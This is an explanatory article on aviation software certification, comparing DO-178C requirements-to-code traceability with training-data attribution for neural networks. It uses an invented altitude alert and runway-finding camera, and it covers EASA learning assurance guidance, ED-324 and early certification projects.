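# Training-data attribution as a substitute for requirements-to-code traceability

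## What requirements-to-code traceability does, and where a neural network breaks it

Requirements-to-code traceability means keeping documented, reviewable links, in both directions, between software's requirements, design and source code. Civil aviation authorities expect these links for all but the least critical airborne software. Training-data attribution, a term from machine learning, covers any method that scores a model's training examples by their effect on a given output.

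Aircraft makers want to use neural networks in flight, but a neural network has no code that implements a particular requirement, so requirements can't be traced to code in the usual way. Training-data attribution might supply a different link, from a network's behavior to the training examples that shaped it. As far as public documents show, no regulator, standards body or applicant has proposed accepting that link as a substitute. Whether it could be one depends first on what requirements-to-code traceability does.

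### The chain in DO-178C

DO-178C is the standard that authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency use to approve airborne software. RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE finished it in 2011. It consists mainly of objectives, and developers have a good deal of freedom in how they meet them. The number of objectives depends on the design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E that reflects the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. Level A has 71 objectives, Level C has 62, Level D has 26 and Level E has none.

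An invented altitude alert is small enough to show the whole chain. Aircraft engineers begin with a system requirement: the crew must get a warning when the aircraft strays more than 200 feet from the altitude they selected. Software engineers then write high-level requirements, which describe what the software does as seen from outside. Here there are two:

- HLR-1: the software shall switch the alert on when measured altitude differs from selected altitude by more than 200 feet.
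- HLR-2: the alert shall come on only after ten successive readings over the limit.

Low-level requirements come below these and are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without further questions. The alert might have just one: add one to a counter at each reading over the limit, up to a maximum of ten; set the counter to zero at any other reading; and switch the alert on while the counter is at ten. The code follows this requirement almost word for word.

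```
if (abs(altitude - selected) > 200) {
    if (count < 10) count = count + 1;
} else {
    count = 0;
}
alert = (count == 10);
```

A test feeds in a deviation of 250 feet. The alert must stay off for nine readings, come on at the tenth, and turn off at a reading of exactly 200 feet. The trace links are the recorded connections from the system requirement to HLR-1, from both high-level requirements to the low-level one, from the low-level requirement to these six lines, and from each requirement to its tests.

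HLR-2 has no parent requirement at system level. The software engineers added the delay so that a gust would not set off a false alarm. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and developers must hand it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA that wrote out the standard's unstated reasoning as an explicit argument, showed why this matters. DO-178C supports a conclusion about safety with evidence only that the software meets its requirements. In general that inference is unsound. It holds here provided the requirements already contain everything safety needs, and a derived requirement could break that condition unless safety assessors see it. At ten readings a second, HLR-2 delays the warning by about a second, and a programmer should not decide whether that is too long. The same condition limits the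 whole method. If someone had written 2,000 feet in the system requirement by mistake, the alert would be useless even though every link was in order.

How far down the chain a developer must go depends on the DAL.

| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Links the developer must show | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | As Level C; also verify any object code that has no trace to source code | Modified condition/decision coverage |
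| B | Hazardous | As Level C | Decision coverage |
| C | Major | As Level D, plus low-level to high-level requirements, source code to low-level requirements, and tests to low-level requirements | Statement coverage |
| D | Minor | High-level to system requirements; tests to high-level requirements | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None | None |

Requirements-to-code traceability in the strict sense begins at Level C, because the standard has no objective for low-level requirements or source code at Level D. Above Level C, the trace links hardly change, but the checking around them increases. Level B, for instance, adds demands for independence, which means that someone other than the author verifies an item. Holloway and Graydon list ten such demands on requirements, code and parameter data at that level. They concern compliance, accuracy and completeness, not the trace links themselves.

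### Five jobs the links do

DO-178C does little to explain why it requires the links. Holloway and Graydon found, for group after group of objectives, that neither the standard nor its companion volume of supporting information explains why meeting those objectives is enough. Some of the reasons therefore have to come from elsewhere. NASA requires similar links on its own projects, and its software handbook gives a fuller explanation.

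The first item on the handbook's list is complete implementation. To check it, a reviewer follows each requirement's links down to the code. If the engineers had written HLR-2 but forgotten to implement it, the reviewer would find nothing linked beneath it, without needing to run the software.

Tracing in the other direction, from code up to requirements, exposes behaviour that nobody asked for. NASA counts the absence of "extra" behaviours among the main benefits of tracing. Suppose a programmer added a line that silences the alert below 1,000 feet because it annoyed the test pilots on approach. No requirement calls for that behaviour, so it is an unintended function, and the line has no link to a requirement. Once the engineers find the line, they can delete it, or write a derived requirement for it and let the safety assessors judge whether a silent alert at low altitude is acceptable.

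Links also show what a change affects. If a new aircraft type needs a limit of 300 feet, the links lead from HLR-1 to one low-level requirement, one line of code and the tests that use 250 feet. The verification evidence for the rest of the software can still be used. A team that lacks this information, or cannot control its changes, can only be safe if it repeats the whole verification after each change.

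Traceability links also support testing, which DO-178C expects to be based on requirements. Linking each test to a requirement lets a reviewer confirm that every requirement has a test, and NASA considers full coverage of requirements practically impossible without such links. The links also give meaning to structural coverage analysis, in which engineers run the requirements-based tests and record which parts of the code they exercise. This analysis checks the existing tests, and Holloway emphasizes in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that it is not a form of testing.

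The measure tightens with the level:

- Statement coverage, at Level C, means that every statement ran at least once.
- Decision coverage, at Level B, means that the tests used every entry and exit point and that every decision came out both true and false.
- Modified condition/decision coverage, at Level A, adds that each condition inside a decision must have changed the outcome on its own.

For the decision "below 1,000 feet and landing gear down", Level A requires three tests: one with both conditions true and two with exactly one true. Testing every combination would take four. With ten conditions, Level A requires at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024. According to Holloway, the committee wanted to explore the logic fully but judged that impractical, so as a compromise it borrowed a method from hardware testing that three aircraft programmes had tried.

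If every test runs at cruising altitude, they all pass, but the coverage record shows that one statement, the line that silences the alert, never ran. Because the tests came from the requirements and every requirement has a test, the engineers know that a requirement is missing, a test is not thorough enough, or the line should not be there. According to DO-178C's supporting information, which Holloway quotes, requirements-based tests may miss code that has no link to a requirement, and "such code could result in unintended functionality". If the engineers had written their tests by reading the code, they would have reached 100% coverage without learning anything about what the code should do.

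Traceability's remaining job is to help investigators find the source of a fault. Suppose a crew reports that the alert stayed silent on approach. An investigator can trace that behaviour to HLR-1 and its tests, then to the code, and then through the version records to the change that introduced the fault and whoever reviewed it. NASA has its projects keep links from requirements to recorded defects and system hazards, which sets up the same route in advance. Under DO-178C, the investigation depends as much on version control as on trace links, because a link is of little use if nobody can tell which version of the code it points to.

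### How training sets the weights

The counterpart to the altitude alert, also invented, is a function that must find the runway in pictures from a camera in an aircraft's nose. One of its high-level requirements is that it shall find a runway at night in rain. (A real requirement would also specify a distance, a rainfall and a success rate.) A neural network is attractive here because nobody knows how to write good rules for finding a runway's outline in the pixels of a dark, rainy image.

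A neural network is a long calculation made up of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple operation to the sum, such as replacing a negative value with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's results are the next layer's inputs. For the runway camera, the network's inputs are the brightness values of an image, and its outputs are eight numbers that give the positions of the runway's four corners. The same operations could read handwriting if the weights had different values. A network that locates runway corners might have several million weights.

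Training is the procedure that sets those values. Engineers collect images, say 100,000 of them, and mark the correct corners on each. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense. The engineers have chosen a formula, the loss, that turns the distance between the output and the correct answer into a single number, larger when the answer is worse. The training program then works out the gradient, which is a list with one entry for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

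$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step.

A network with a single weight is enough to see it work. Let the output be the weight times the input, with the weight at 2, the input at 2 and the correct answer at 6. The output is 4. If the loss is the square of the error, it comes to 4, and the gradient is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8. With a step size of 0.05 the weight moves to 2.4, the output to 4.8 and the loss down to 1.44. The program does this for millions of weights at once, over batch after batch of images, until the loss stops falling on images that it has held back. Then the engineers freeze the weights, and in flight the network only calculates. (Networks that go on changing in service exist too, but current efforts in aviation mostly leave them out.)

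After training, each weight is its random starting value plus the sum of many small corrections, and almost every training image has contributed to almost every weight. The explanation for a weight's value is therefore in the training data, since no engineer chose that value to meet a requirement or for any other reason.

### Where the chain stops

The upper part of the chain survives for the runway camera. A system requirement leads to the high-level requirement about night and rain, and that leads to a test on a few thousand pictures of wet runways in the dark. The trouble starts below. There is source code, and in outline it looks like this:

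```
for each layer:
    for each neuron:
        total = bias
        for each input:
            total = total + weight * input
        output = max(0, total)
```

(From here on, "weights" includes the bias, another number learned for each neuron during training.) These lines trace easily to low-level requirements about multiplication and addition, but not to requirements about night or rain. They would be identical in a network that detected swimming pools. How the network handles night and rain depends on the values of a very large number of weights.

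Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) conclude in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that a machine-learning model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives, a problem they call the traceability issue. They assume that people cannot in practice match the values of trained weights to particular functions, which nobody has proved. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, make the weaker claim that uninterpretable weights limit the ability to capture direct links. The weaker claim is enough for certification purposes, because a reviewer must be able to check a trace link and cannot check a requirement against several million weights.

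DO-178C has a category for files that alter what a program does without altering its code, such as configuration tables. Weights seem to fit this category, but the developer must then verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider practical for a small table and impossible for a large network. They prefer to treat the trained model as the low-level requirements, much as engineers already do with design models in control software, and to write the code from it. The code is then easy to trace to the low-level requirements, but the break in traceability moves up one step, because those requirements are several million numbers that do not trace to "at night in rain". No Level D objective covers the low-level requirements, which is how the first neural network projects could avoid the problem, but it remains from Level C upwards.

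Without the links, most of what they did for the altitude alert is lost. A reviewer can see from tests that the camera finds runways in the rain, but can't find where the network implements that requirement or spot a part of the network that has no requirement. If the engineers add 500 pictures of snow and train again, nearly every weight changes, so an analysis of the change has to count everything as affected. An investigator who wants to know why the camera missed a runway in Bergen can recover the exact picture, weights and arithmetic and reproduce the result, but won't find a mistake in any of them.

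Structural coverage, by contrast, becomes too easy to achieve. The outline above contains no branch that depends on what is in the picture, so any image, even a black one, sends the program through every line. A developer can therefore satisfy the structural coverage measures in DO-178C with one photograph. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a single random input reached 100% code coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues make the same point about neurons, writing that every input exercises all of them "to some degree". That qualification matters because many neurons output zero for a given picture, and researchers have tried to build finer measures based on which neurons become active. Dmitriev and colleagues thought in 2022 that such methods were often still at an early stage.

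Without trace links from requirements to code, developers also lose a way to detect unintended function. Suppose that all the rainy night pictures in the training set came from airports with the same bright approach lights. Because of this choice of pictures, training may well settle on weights that respond to the lights and hardly at all to the runway, since that lowers the loss just as effectively. No requirement calls for a detector of approach lights, so this is an unintended function, just like the line that silenced the alert, and it could be dangerous at an airport with dimmer lights. Yet no statement in the code corresponds to it, so reviewers have no stray line to find. If the test pictures come from the same airports, every test passes and coverage is 100%.

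### The statement of concerns

The aviation industry reached much the same conclusion. In 2019, EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering standards body, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in aircraft and air traffic systems. Its first publication was a list of problems, which SAE issued as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021) and EUROCAE as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (ER-022). It examines whether current standards for software, hardware and whole systems are compatible with the way people develop machine learning. EUROCAE announced it as an analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used".

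The committee described the gap on one slide for an August 2025 meeting with the FAA. The slide, from SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrasts conventional engineering, which has "source code traceable to functional requirements", with engineering from data, where the "low level design developed by the machine is not directly traceable to functional needs". The word "directly" leaves room for an indirect link, but the slide does not propose one. Bezzecchi and colleagues, summarising the full document, report wider concerns, including that gaps in the training data can lead to unintended behaviour and that conventional verification is poor at predicting or detecting it. The approach lights example shows that these two concerns are connected, and they are the closest the industry's own account comes to the idea behind attribution.

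The gap has not closed since. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the June 2026 final report of a three-year American project, still recommends developing standards and certification processes specific to AI. The joint committee is writing such a standard, ED-324, and in 2025 hoped to publish it by June 2026. The committee's public page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first issue will go no higher than DAL C. Since DO-178C requires no link to code at Level D, Level C is the lowest level at which a substitute for the missing link would be needed.

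## What aviation guidance already requires of training data

A developer who cannot link requirements to code can still document the data used to train the network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out in some detail what to document in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper whose second issue came out in March 2024. Level 1 AI assists a person, and Level 2 AI cooperates with one.

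EASA's concept paper lists objectives, each with a code such as DA-04. Many come with an "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's current idea of how a company could satisfy the objective. The paper is guidance and has no legal force. The codes below are from Issue 2, and later documents may number the same objectives differently.

Learning assurance is a set of planned steps to find and correct errors in a process where behaviour comes from data. The aim is a trained model that does what its developers intended, performs well enough, and keeps doing so on new inputs. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming back up the right. EASA draws the process for trained models as a W, which is two Vs in a row. The first V ends with a trained model that has passed its tests, and the second ends with the same model running on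 the aircraft's hardware.

### From a requirement to a specification for data

The traceability chain starts with requirements, as it does for conventional software. Under DA-02, the applicant (the company seeking approval) writes down the safety, security, functional, operational and interface requirements for the machine-learning component. "Find a runway at night in rain" is one of the functional requirements.

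Under DA-03, the applicant describes the conditions as a list of parameters with ranges, called the operational design domain (ODD), and the component only has to work inside it. For the runway camera, night becomes a range of light levels, and rain becomes, for example, anything up to 10 millimetres an hour. EASA also expects some parameters that nobody would list for the whole aircraft, such as the camera's contrast or the blur from vibration. One range may depend on another, so the camera might have to find a runway from 5 kilometres in dry air but only from 2 kilometres in heavy rain.

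Each parameter traces to the matching system-level condition, if one exists. The component's range may be narrower than the system's or, in exceptional cases, wider if training on harder conditions improves performance.

Next come the requirements on the data themselves, called data quality requirements (DQRs). Under DA-04 the applicant has to cover at least:

- the relevance of the data to the intended use;
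- the ability to determine where the data came from;
- the way people or programs annotate them;
- their format, accuracy and resolution;
- their traceability from the origin through every operation to the last one;
- protection against corruption in storage, processing and transmission;
- the completeness and representativeness of the data sets;
- the degree of independence between the training, validation and test sets.

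For the runway camera, one DQR might be that every marked corner lies within two pixels of its true position. Another might be that at least 3,000 training pictures show rain at night, and that these come from at least 20 airports.

The second of these lets a reviewer go from "at night in rain" through two ODD parameters to the DQR, and from there to the 3,000 pictures. Under DM-01 the applicant collects data to match the ODD and the DQRs, so this path exists in practice, although EASA does not ask for it as a formal trace link. The guidance therefore already connects requirements to training data, and attribution would have to connect that data to what the network does.

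EASA started its list from ED-76A, the European standard for processing aeronautical data such as the runway coordinates in a navigation database. It then adapted the list to learning, for example by including the quality of annotations. This origin helps to explain the list's limits. An aircraft carries its navigation database, so if a cockpit display puts the start of a runway 90 metres too far east, an engineer can look up the stored coordinate and trace it back to the survey. That is enough because the display shows the stored value more or less as it is.

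A training image reaches the aircraft only as a small contribution to millions of weights, so a record of its origin explains much less about what the crew sees than an equally good record for aeronautical data does. Werner (2026) argues in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that DO-178 and DO-200B, the American equivalent of ED-76A, are among the standards that are insufficient for AI because development has shifted from requirements-driven to data-driven.

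DQRs can become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. EASA might accept some overlap between the test set and the training and validation sets for a component of low criticality, but it expects strict independence for a more critical one. Under DA-07, experts in the aircraft system and in the component also review the ODD to check that its parameters and ranges are correct and complete.

Some requirements that come out of this work have no parent at system level, like the ten-reading delay in the altitude alert. The runway camera's engineers might decide to crop the top third of every picture because it usually shows only sky, even though no system requirement mentions cropping. But when the aircraft pitches down, the runway moves up in the picture and may fall in the cropped part. Under DA-05 the crop also becomes a requirement on the flying system, since a network trained on cropped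 pictures needs cropped pictures in flight. Under DA-08 the applicant shows that every such derived requirement has reached the people who assess the system's safety, and under DA-09 that somebody has validated it and worked out its effect on safety. EASA has carried this rule over from conventional software to data almost unchanged.

### One picture through the chain

In this invented example, a camera on a test aircraft took one of the training pictures at night, in rain, two kilometres from a runway.

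Under DM-01, the picture's source is a flight, a camera and a moment in the recording, which an engineer can look up. Data from outside are harder to trace. If the team had bought the picture from a supplier, EASA would let the team treat a later stage, such as the delivery, as the origin, as long as it made clear how the data had been managed up to that point. If the team has too few pictures of some condition, it may flip or rotate existing ones or generate artificial ones in a simulator.

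The runway's four corners then have to be marked. Under objective DM-02-SL, the applicant makes sure that these labels meet the DQRs. SL stands for supervised learning, in which each example comes with its correct answer. A contractor or a program can do the marking, but the applicant writes the rules and sets the quality a supplier has to reach. Rain makes marking difficult because wet tarmac reflects the lights and blurs the edge of the runway, so two annotators may well put the same corner several pixels apart.

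The operations that turn a camera frame into an input for the network come next, and the applicant defines and documents them under DM-03 and DM-04. In this case there are three. One script crops the top third of the frame, another merges each square of four pixels into one, and the last rescales brightness from the camera's range of 0 to 255 to a range of 0 to 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

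A pixel at 51 becomes 0.2. (DM-05 covers features that engineers design by hand, and it often does not apply to image networks, which learn their own.)

EASA wants a mechanism that keeps the data within the DQRs after each such step. For example, cropping 360 rows from the top of a picture 1,080 rows high changes the position of every corner, so the script must also subtract 360 from the vertical coordinates in the labels. If one version of the script left the labels unchanged, thousands of labels would be wrong in the same way. An engineer could find and repair them only with a record of which version had processed which picture.

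Under DM-06, the picture goes into one of three sets. The network learns from the training set, and the engineers use the validation set to compare candidate networks and the test set to verify the result. For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to share no data point with the other two. Taken literally, that isn't enough for video, because consecutive frames at 25 frames a second are almost identical. If one were in the training set and the next in the test set, the test would partly measure what the network had memorized. A sensible DQR would require all the frames from one approach to be in the same set.

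Finally, the applicant verifies the data under DM-07. EASA outlines methods for checking several properties of the data. One way to check completeness is to divide the ODD into boxes and count the pictures in each. Three levels of light, three of rain and five of distance give 45 boxes. A set of 100,000 pictures would average more than 2,000 per box, but the box for heavy rain at night and long range may be nearly empty.

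The method gets harder to apply as parameters are added. Ten parameters with five levels each make 9,765,625 boxes, nearly 100 for every picture. EASA accepts that completeness needs case-by-case work with several methods and, usually, a lot of expert judgement. It took that conclusion from the MLEAP research project. EASA says Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and Numalis spent two years on the project looking for concrete ways to comply with learning assurance.

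The requirement for checking the trained model is lighter. Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that the performance evaluation covered all pairs of ODD parameters. If that means every pairing of levels, ten parameters with five levels each make 1,125 combinations, and each image covers 45 of them. Like modified condition/decision coverage, this is a compromise that leaves some combinations untested, so it can miss a fault that needs three conditions together.

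Representativeness is separate from completeness. A data set can include images from every category of operating conditions and still have too many taken on sunny afternoons. Standard statistical tests can compare the distribution of a simple quantity, such as brightness or time of day, with the one expected in service. EASA warns that such tests may be too superficial for images, because nobody can specify every possible background.

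The bright approach lights in all the rainy night pictures from the earlier example are a background of this kind. If no ODD parameter described them, every box would still look full. EASA lists "errors introduced by collecting data from a single source" among the things to look for, so a careful reviewer might ask which airports the pictures came from, and the records would contain the answer. The applicant has another chance to catch the problem under DM-08, when it reassesses the ODD and the data sets after verifying the finished model. But somebody would have to suspect the lights, and the records would not show whether the network had come to rely on them.

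An applicant who follows DM-07-4, the clause on data traceability, sets up "unambiguous traceability from the data sets to the source data" and covers the intermediate data as well. EASA adds, "Each operation should be shown to be reproducible." Rerunning the three scripts on the original frame should therefore produce the picture in the data set. DM-07-4 is an anticipated means of compliance, so an applicant could propose another way to comply. Traceability itself is harder to avoid, because it is also listed under DA-04.

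A record that satisfied all this might look as follows.

```
source       test flight 12, nose camera, frame 30,415
conditions   night, rain 4 mm/h, 2.0 km from runway
label        annotator 7, checked by annotator 3
operations   crop v1.3, merge v1.3, rescale v2.0
data set     training set v7 (80,000 pictures)
model        runway network v4.2
```

### Where the chain ends

The last line of the record depends on configuration management. Under CM-01, the applicant keeps versions of everything that goes into the model, controls changes to it and archives it. EASA expects this to cover the collected data, the three data sets used for the frozen model, and the tools that transformed the data. The applicant also documents the result of training under LM-05 and provides evidence under LM-07-SL that the training process is reproducible. An investigator can then establish that version 4.2 of the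 network was trained on version 7 of the training set, which included this picture.

An investigator who wants to know why the camera missed a runway can trace that output through the records only as far as the model version and its full training set of 80,000 pictures. Every other output of version 4.2, right or wrong, traces to the same pictures. The altitude alert's traceability would have been equally poor if its records had shown only that version 3 of the requirements led to version 3 of the code.

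None of EASA's objectives on learning assurance, configuration management or explainability for developers and investigators requires a link from an output back to particular training examples, though a few come close to requiring one.

Among the requirements on data, LM-11 comes closest to attribution. The applicant analyses how stable the learning algorithm is under small changes to the training set, such as replaced data points, added noise or wrong labels. An engineer might swap 1% of the pictures, retrain and compare the two networks. Researchers check attribution scores with the same type of experiment, but the applicant wants to show that small changes make little difference overall, and doesn't have to find out which picture matters to which output.

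LM-04 connects data to behaviour through statistics. The applicant provides a generalisation bound, which is a limit on how far performance in service can differ from performance in development, together with the probability that the limit holds. In one classical form, which EASA gives as an example, the gap stays below

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the limit fails, and $d$ measures how complicated the family of models is. For 80,000 pictures, a $\delta$ of 5% and a $d$ of 1,000, the limit is 25 percentage points, which is far too loose to be of use on an aircraft. For a network with several million weights $d$ is so large that the formula gives no useful limit at all.

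EASA concedes that bounds for neural networks are often too large unless the amount of training data is unreasonably high, and for now it points applicants to bounds they can calculate from a large test set. Even a tight bound would not help the investigator, because the formula includes the number of pictures but nothing about what they show.

Under the explainability objective EXP-01, the applicant lists the people other than end users who need explanations, including at least engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. Under EXP-02, the applicant describes what they need. EASA wants the explanations to strengthen the link between input and output, help detect bias that remains in the model, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviours. EASA also admits that the W-shaped process alone may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough.

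The applicant then chooses its methods under EXP-03. EASA mentions the saliency map, which marks the parts of an input picture that most affected the output. If a network had learned to rely on approach lights, the map would probably mark the lights and leave the runway unmarked, which might be enough for an engineer to discover the fault. For this purpose, a saliency map is a strong alternative to attribution and takes much less computation. But it describes only the input picture, so the engineer would still have to guess which training pictures had caused the fault.

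Another method on the list, maximally activating inputs, finds the inputs that make a given neuron respond most strongly. Engineers can search the training set for these inputs, but a training picture can produce a strong response in the finished network without having had much effect on its weights, so this is not attribution either. EASA calls its list illustrative and expects research to add to it. EXP-03 would not prevent an applicant from naming attribution as one of its methods, if the scores proved accurate enough.

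The required records would allow an attempt at attribution. Under EXP-09, the applicant provides a way to record operational data. For accident investigation, EASA expects enough data to reconstruct the exact sequence of inputs and outputs, stored in crashworthy memory if the system is airborne. With the archives kept under CM-01, an investigator would also have the weights that processed the image from the failed approach and the images used to train them. Attribution methods start from much the same material.

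An exception applies when an applicant buys a finished model off the shelf. The data objectives then cover only the new test set that the applicant assembles. The applicant relies first on the supplier's documentation for the objectives on how the model was trained, and has to meet them itself only if that documentation falls short. The training data may stay with the supplier.

Something similar happens when developers of image systems take a model that somebody else trained on everyday photographs and continue training it on their own pictures, a common practice. The data objectives then apply to the developers' own pictures. For the original model, EASA asks them to analyze its functions, deactivate unused ones, and control its version and documents. The runway camera's chain could then cover 80,000 runway pictures but omit a million photographs on which the network was first trained.

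The missing link also affects how much work must be repeated after a change. EASA considers the case of a company that wants to take a function approved for one airport and use it at another. The company can keep its DQRs, but all the objectives from LM-04 to LM-15 apply again, from generalisation bounds through training and testing to the final description of the model. By contrast, changing the altitude alert's limit to 300 feet affected one line of code and a few tests. The guidance gives an applicant no way to confine a change to one part of a network.

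In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) wrote that "the behaviour of the model cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it, and that requirements passed down from the system may not describe that behaviour fully. The questions it suggests authorities ask applicants include how they selected, labelled and protected their data sets, and how they verified that the model performs its intended function. None of the suggested questions concerns how particular data led to particular behaviour.

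### The rules in late 2026

Binding European rules are still in draft. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, which is a draft for public comment. According to EASA, it sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gives the proposal's scope as Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from data. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, includes data governance among its main subjects.

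Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet responded to them as of 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA also planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation, but had not issued it by September.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. It also adds symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Reinforcement learning makes data traceability harder because the model's own actions produce much of the data it learns from, and there may be no fixed data set to trace back to a source.

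American work has approached the problem by examining the trained model. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* evaluates current verification and validation methods for uses that include autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. Records of where the data came from can support such checks but cannot replace them, because a perfectly documented training set can still produce a network that responds to the wrong features.

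ED-324 (ARP6983 in its SAE edition), the joint committee's own standard, is still a draft, due at the end of December 2026. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then invited public comments from August to mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The joint committee had planned to publish a companion volume of use cases in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now gives 30 June 2027 as the target for it and for the supporting information. If both dates hold, applicants will have the standard for six months before they have the use cases and supporting information.

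The first issue will go no higher than DAL C, and its August 2025 draft covers only supervised learning that stops before the model enters service. The draft also excludes information security and human factors, and it leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue.

Within those limits, the committee sets system-level requirements for performance, data quality and process. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the approach as performance-based and write that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". On that view, the developers of the runway camera mainly have to show how often it misses a runway and that the aircraft can tolerate that rate.

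## How neural network projects have met certification objectives without the missing link

Collins Aerospace, an American avionics maker, has agreed with the FAA on how to show that one airborne neural network complies with the rules. The network's function, called Recommended Cruise Level, is to suggest a good altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can do the same job but needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact network.

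The FAA handles novel certification questions through issue papers, in which it and an applicant settle how the applicant will show compliance. Collins began with a white paper that described:

- the network's design, its intended use and its ODD;
- the data sets, the way Collins collected and curated them, and the training procedure, including tools and parameter choices;
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements, including those for accuracy and reliability.

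The FAA approved the resulting issue paper, which applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. Approving an issue paper settles a method without approving any equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who include a Collins engineer, report that being only one component of a larger product did not reduce the usual assurance demands on the network.

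They do not report how the issue paper treated traceability. The question was probably easy at DAL D, which does not require the missing link. It may also have helped that the conventional algorithm could supply the right altitude for as many test inputs as Collins wanted. Nobody has a comparable algorithm for finding runways in the rain. Recommended Cruise Level is therefore weak evidence of how the FAA would treat the missing link at a level that requires it.

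The FAA's 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize it, expects applicants to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements. In meetings with industry, though, the FAA has asked for requirements on measurable characteristics of the trained model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. It also counts a model's behaviour as unintended only when it occurs outside the model's ODD. By that definition, a runway camera's reliance on bright approach lights is not unintended behaviour inside its ODD, even though it raises the error rate at some airports.

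### A sign reader at Level D

The most detailed public example is a research project. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes a hypothetical camera system that reads airport signs while an aircraft taxies. One version reads the signs out to the pilot, at DAL D. Another version brakes the aircraft if it is about to pass a "do not enter" sign, at DAL C. The most critical version would help to steer an aircraft with no pilot, at DAL B or A.

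The researchers built the DAL D version with 500 pictures from a flight simulator, using 55% of them for training. They also tested it on about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network had to exceed 95% average precision, and it exceeded 99% on the combined test pictures. With so few pictures, this result is better evidence about the certification paperwork than about whether the network would work at a real airport.

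DO-178C has 43 verification objectives, and only nine apply at Level D. One of the nine requires high-level requirements to trace to system requirements. Researchers on one project met it by using a single set of written requirements as both. They also treated the training pictures as high-level requirements, because the pictures determine what the network does, and used peer review to check that the pictures traced to the written requirements. They sorted the test pictures into folders named after the requirement each group covered, so a reviewer could see that every requirement had a test.

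Treating the training pictures as requirements makes them part of the traceability chain. But a reviewer can only check that a picture belongs under a higher-level requirement, not what the network learned from it.

The researchers also had to find out why the network at first did worse on the test pictures than on the validation pictures. They reviewed the failures, and the most common causes were too few training pictures of a particular condition and errors in the simulator setup that put the boxes around signs in slightly the wrong place. Finding the causes of faults is one use of traceability, and the researchers did it without attribution on a training set of about 275 pictures. Doing the same with the runway camera's 80,000 pictures would be much harder, so attribution could be more useful there.

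### Code that traces to a trained model

Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained model as the low-level requirements, an idea they took from an example in DO-331, the DO-178C supplement on model-based development. In their version, training takes place at system level, before the software process begins. The software engineers then receive a frozen model and have to reproduce it.

For the runway camera, a reviewer could match each layer of the model to a loop in the code, and each table of weights to its layer. Engineers can then run the same pictures through the model and the finished code and compare the outputs, which is called back-to-back testing. The outputs may differ slightly if, for example, the aircraft's computer stores a weight of 0.8173 as 0.82, so the engineers might require the two positions for each runway corner to be within a tenth of a pixel of each other on 10,000 pictures.

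According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft ED-324 process places this comparison at the level of the whole system or software, because engineers cannot verify a copy's fidelity on one item alone. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report written to inform the FAA, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) call the copy an "executable equivalent" of the trained model and want evidence of how both perform. Their list of evidence includes traceability, but only "where applicable".

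Tracing code to the model restores part of the traceability that the altitude alert had. If a programmer added a line to the runway camera's code that suppressed the output below 1,000 feet, a reviewer could find it because it would have no counterpart in the model. The reviewer could also find a layer that the programmer left out.

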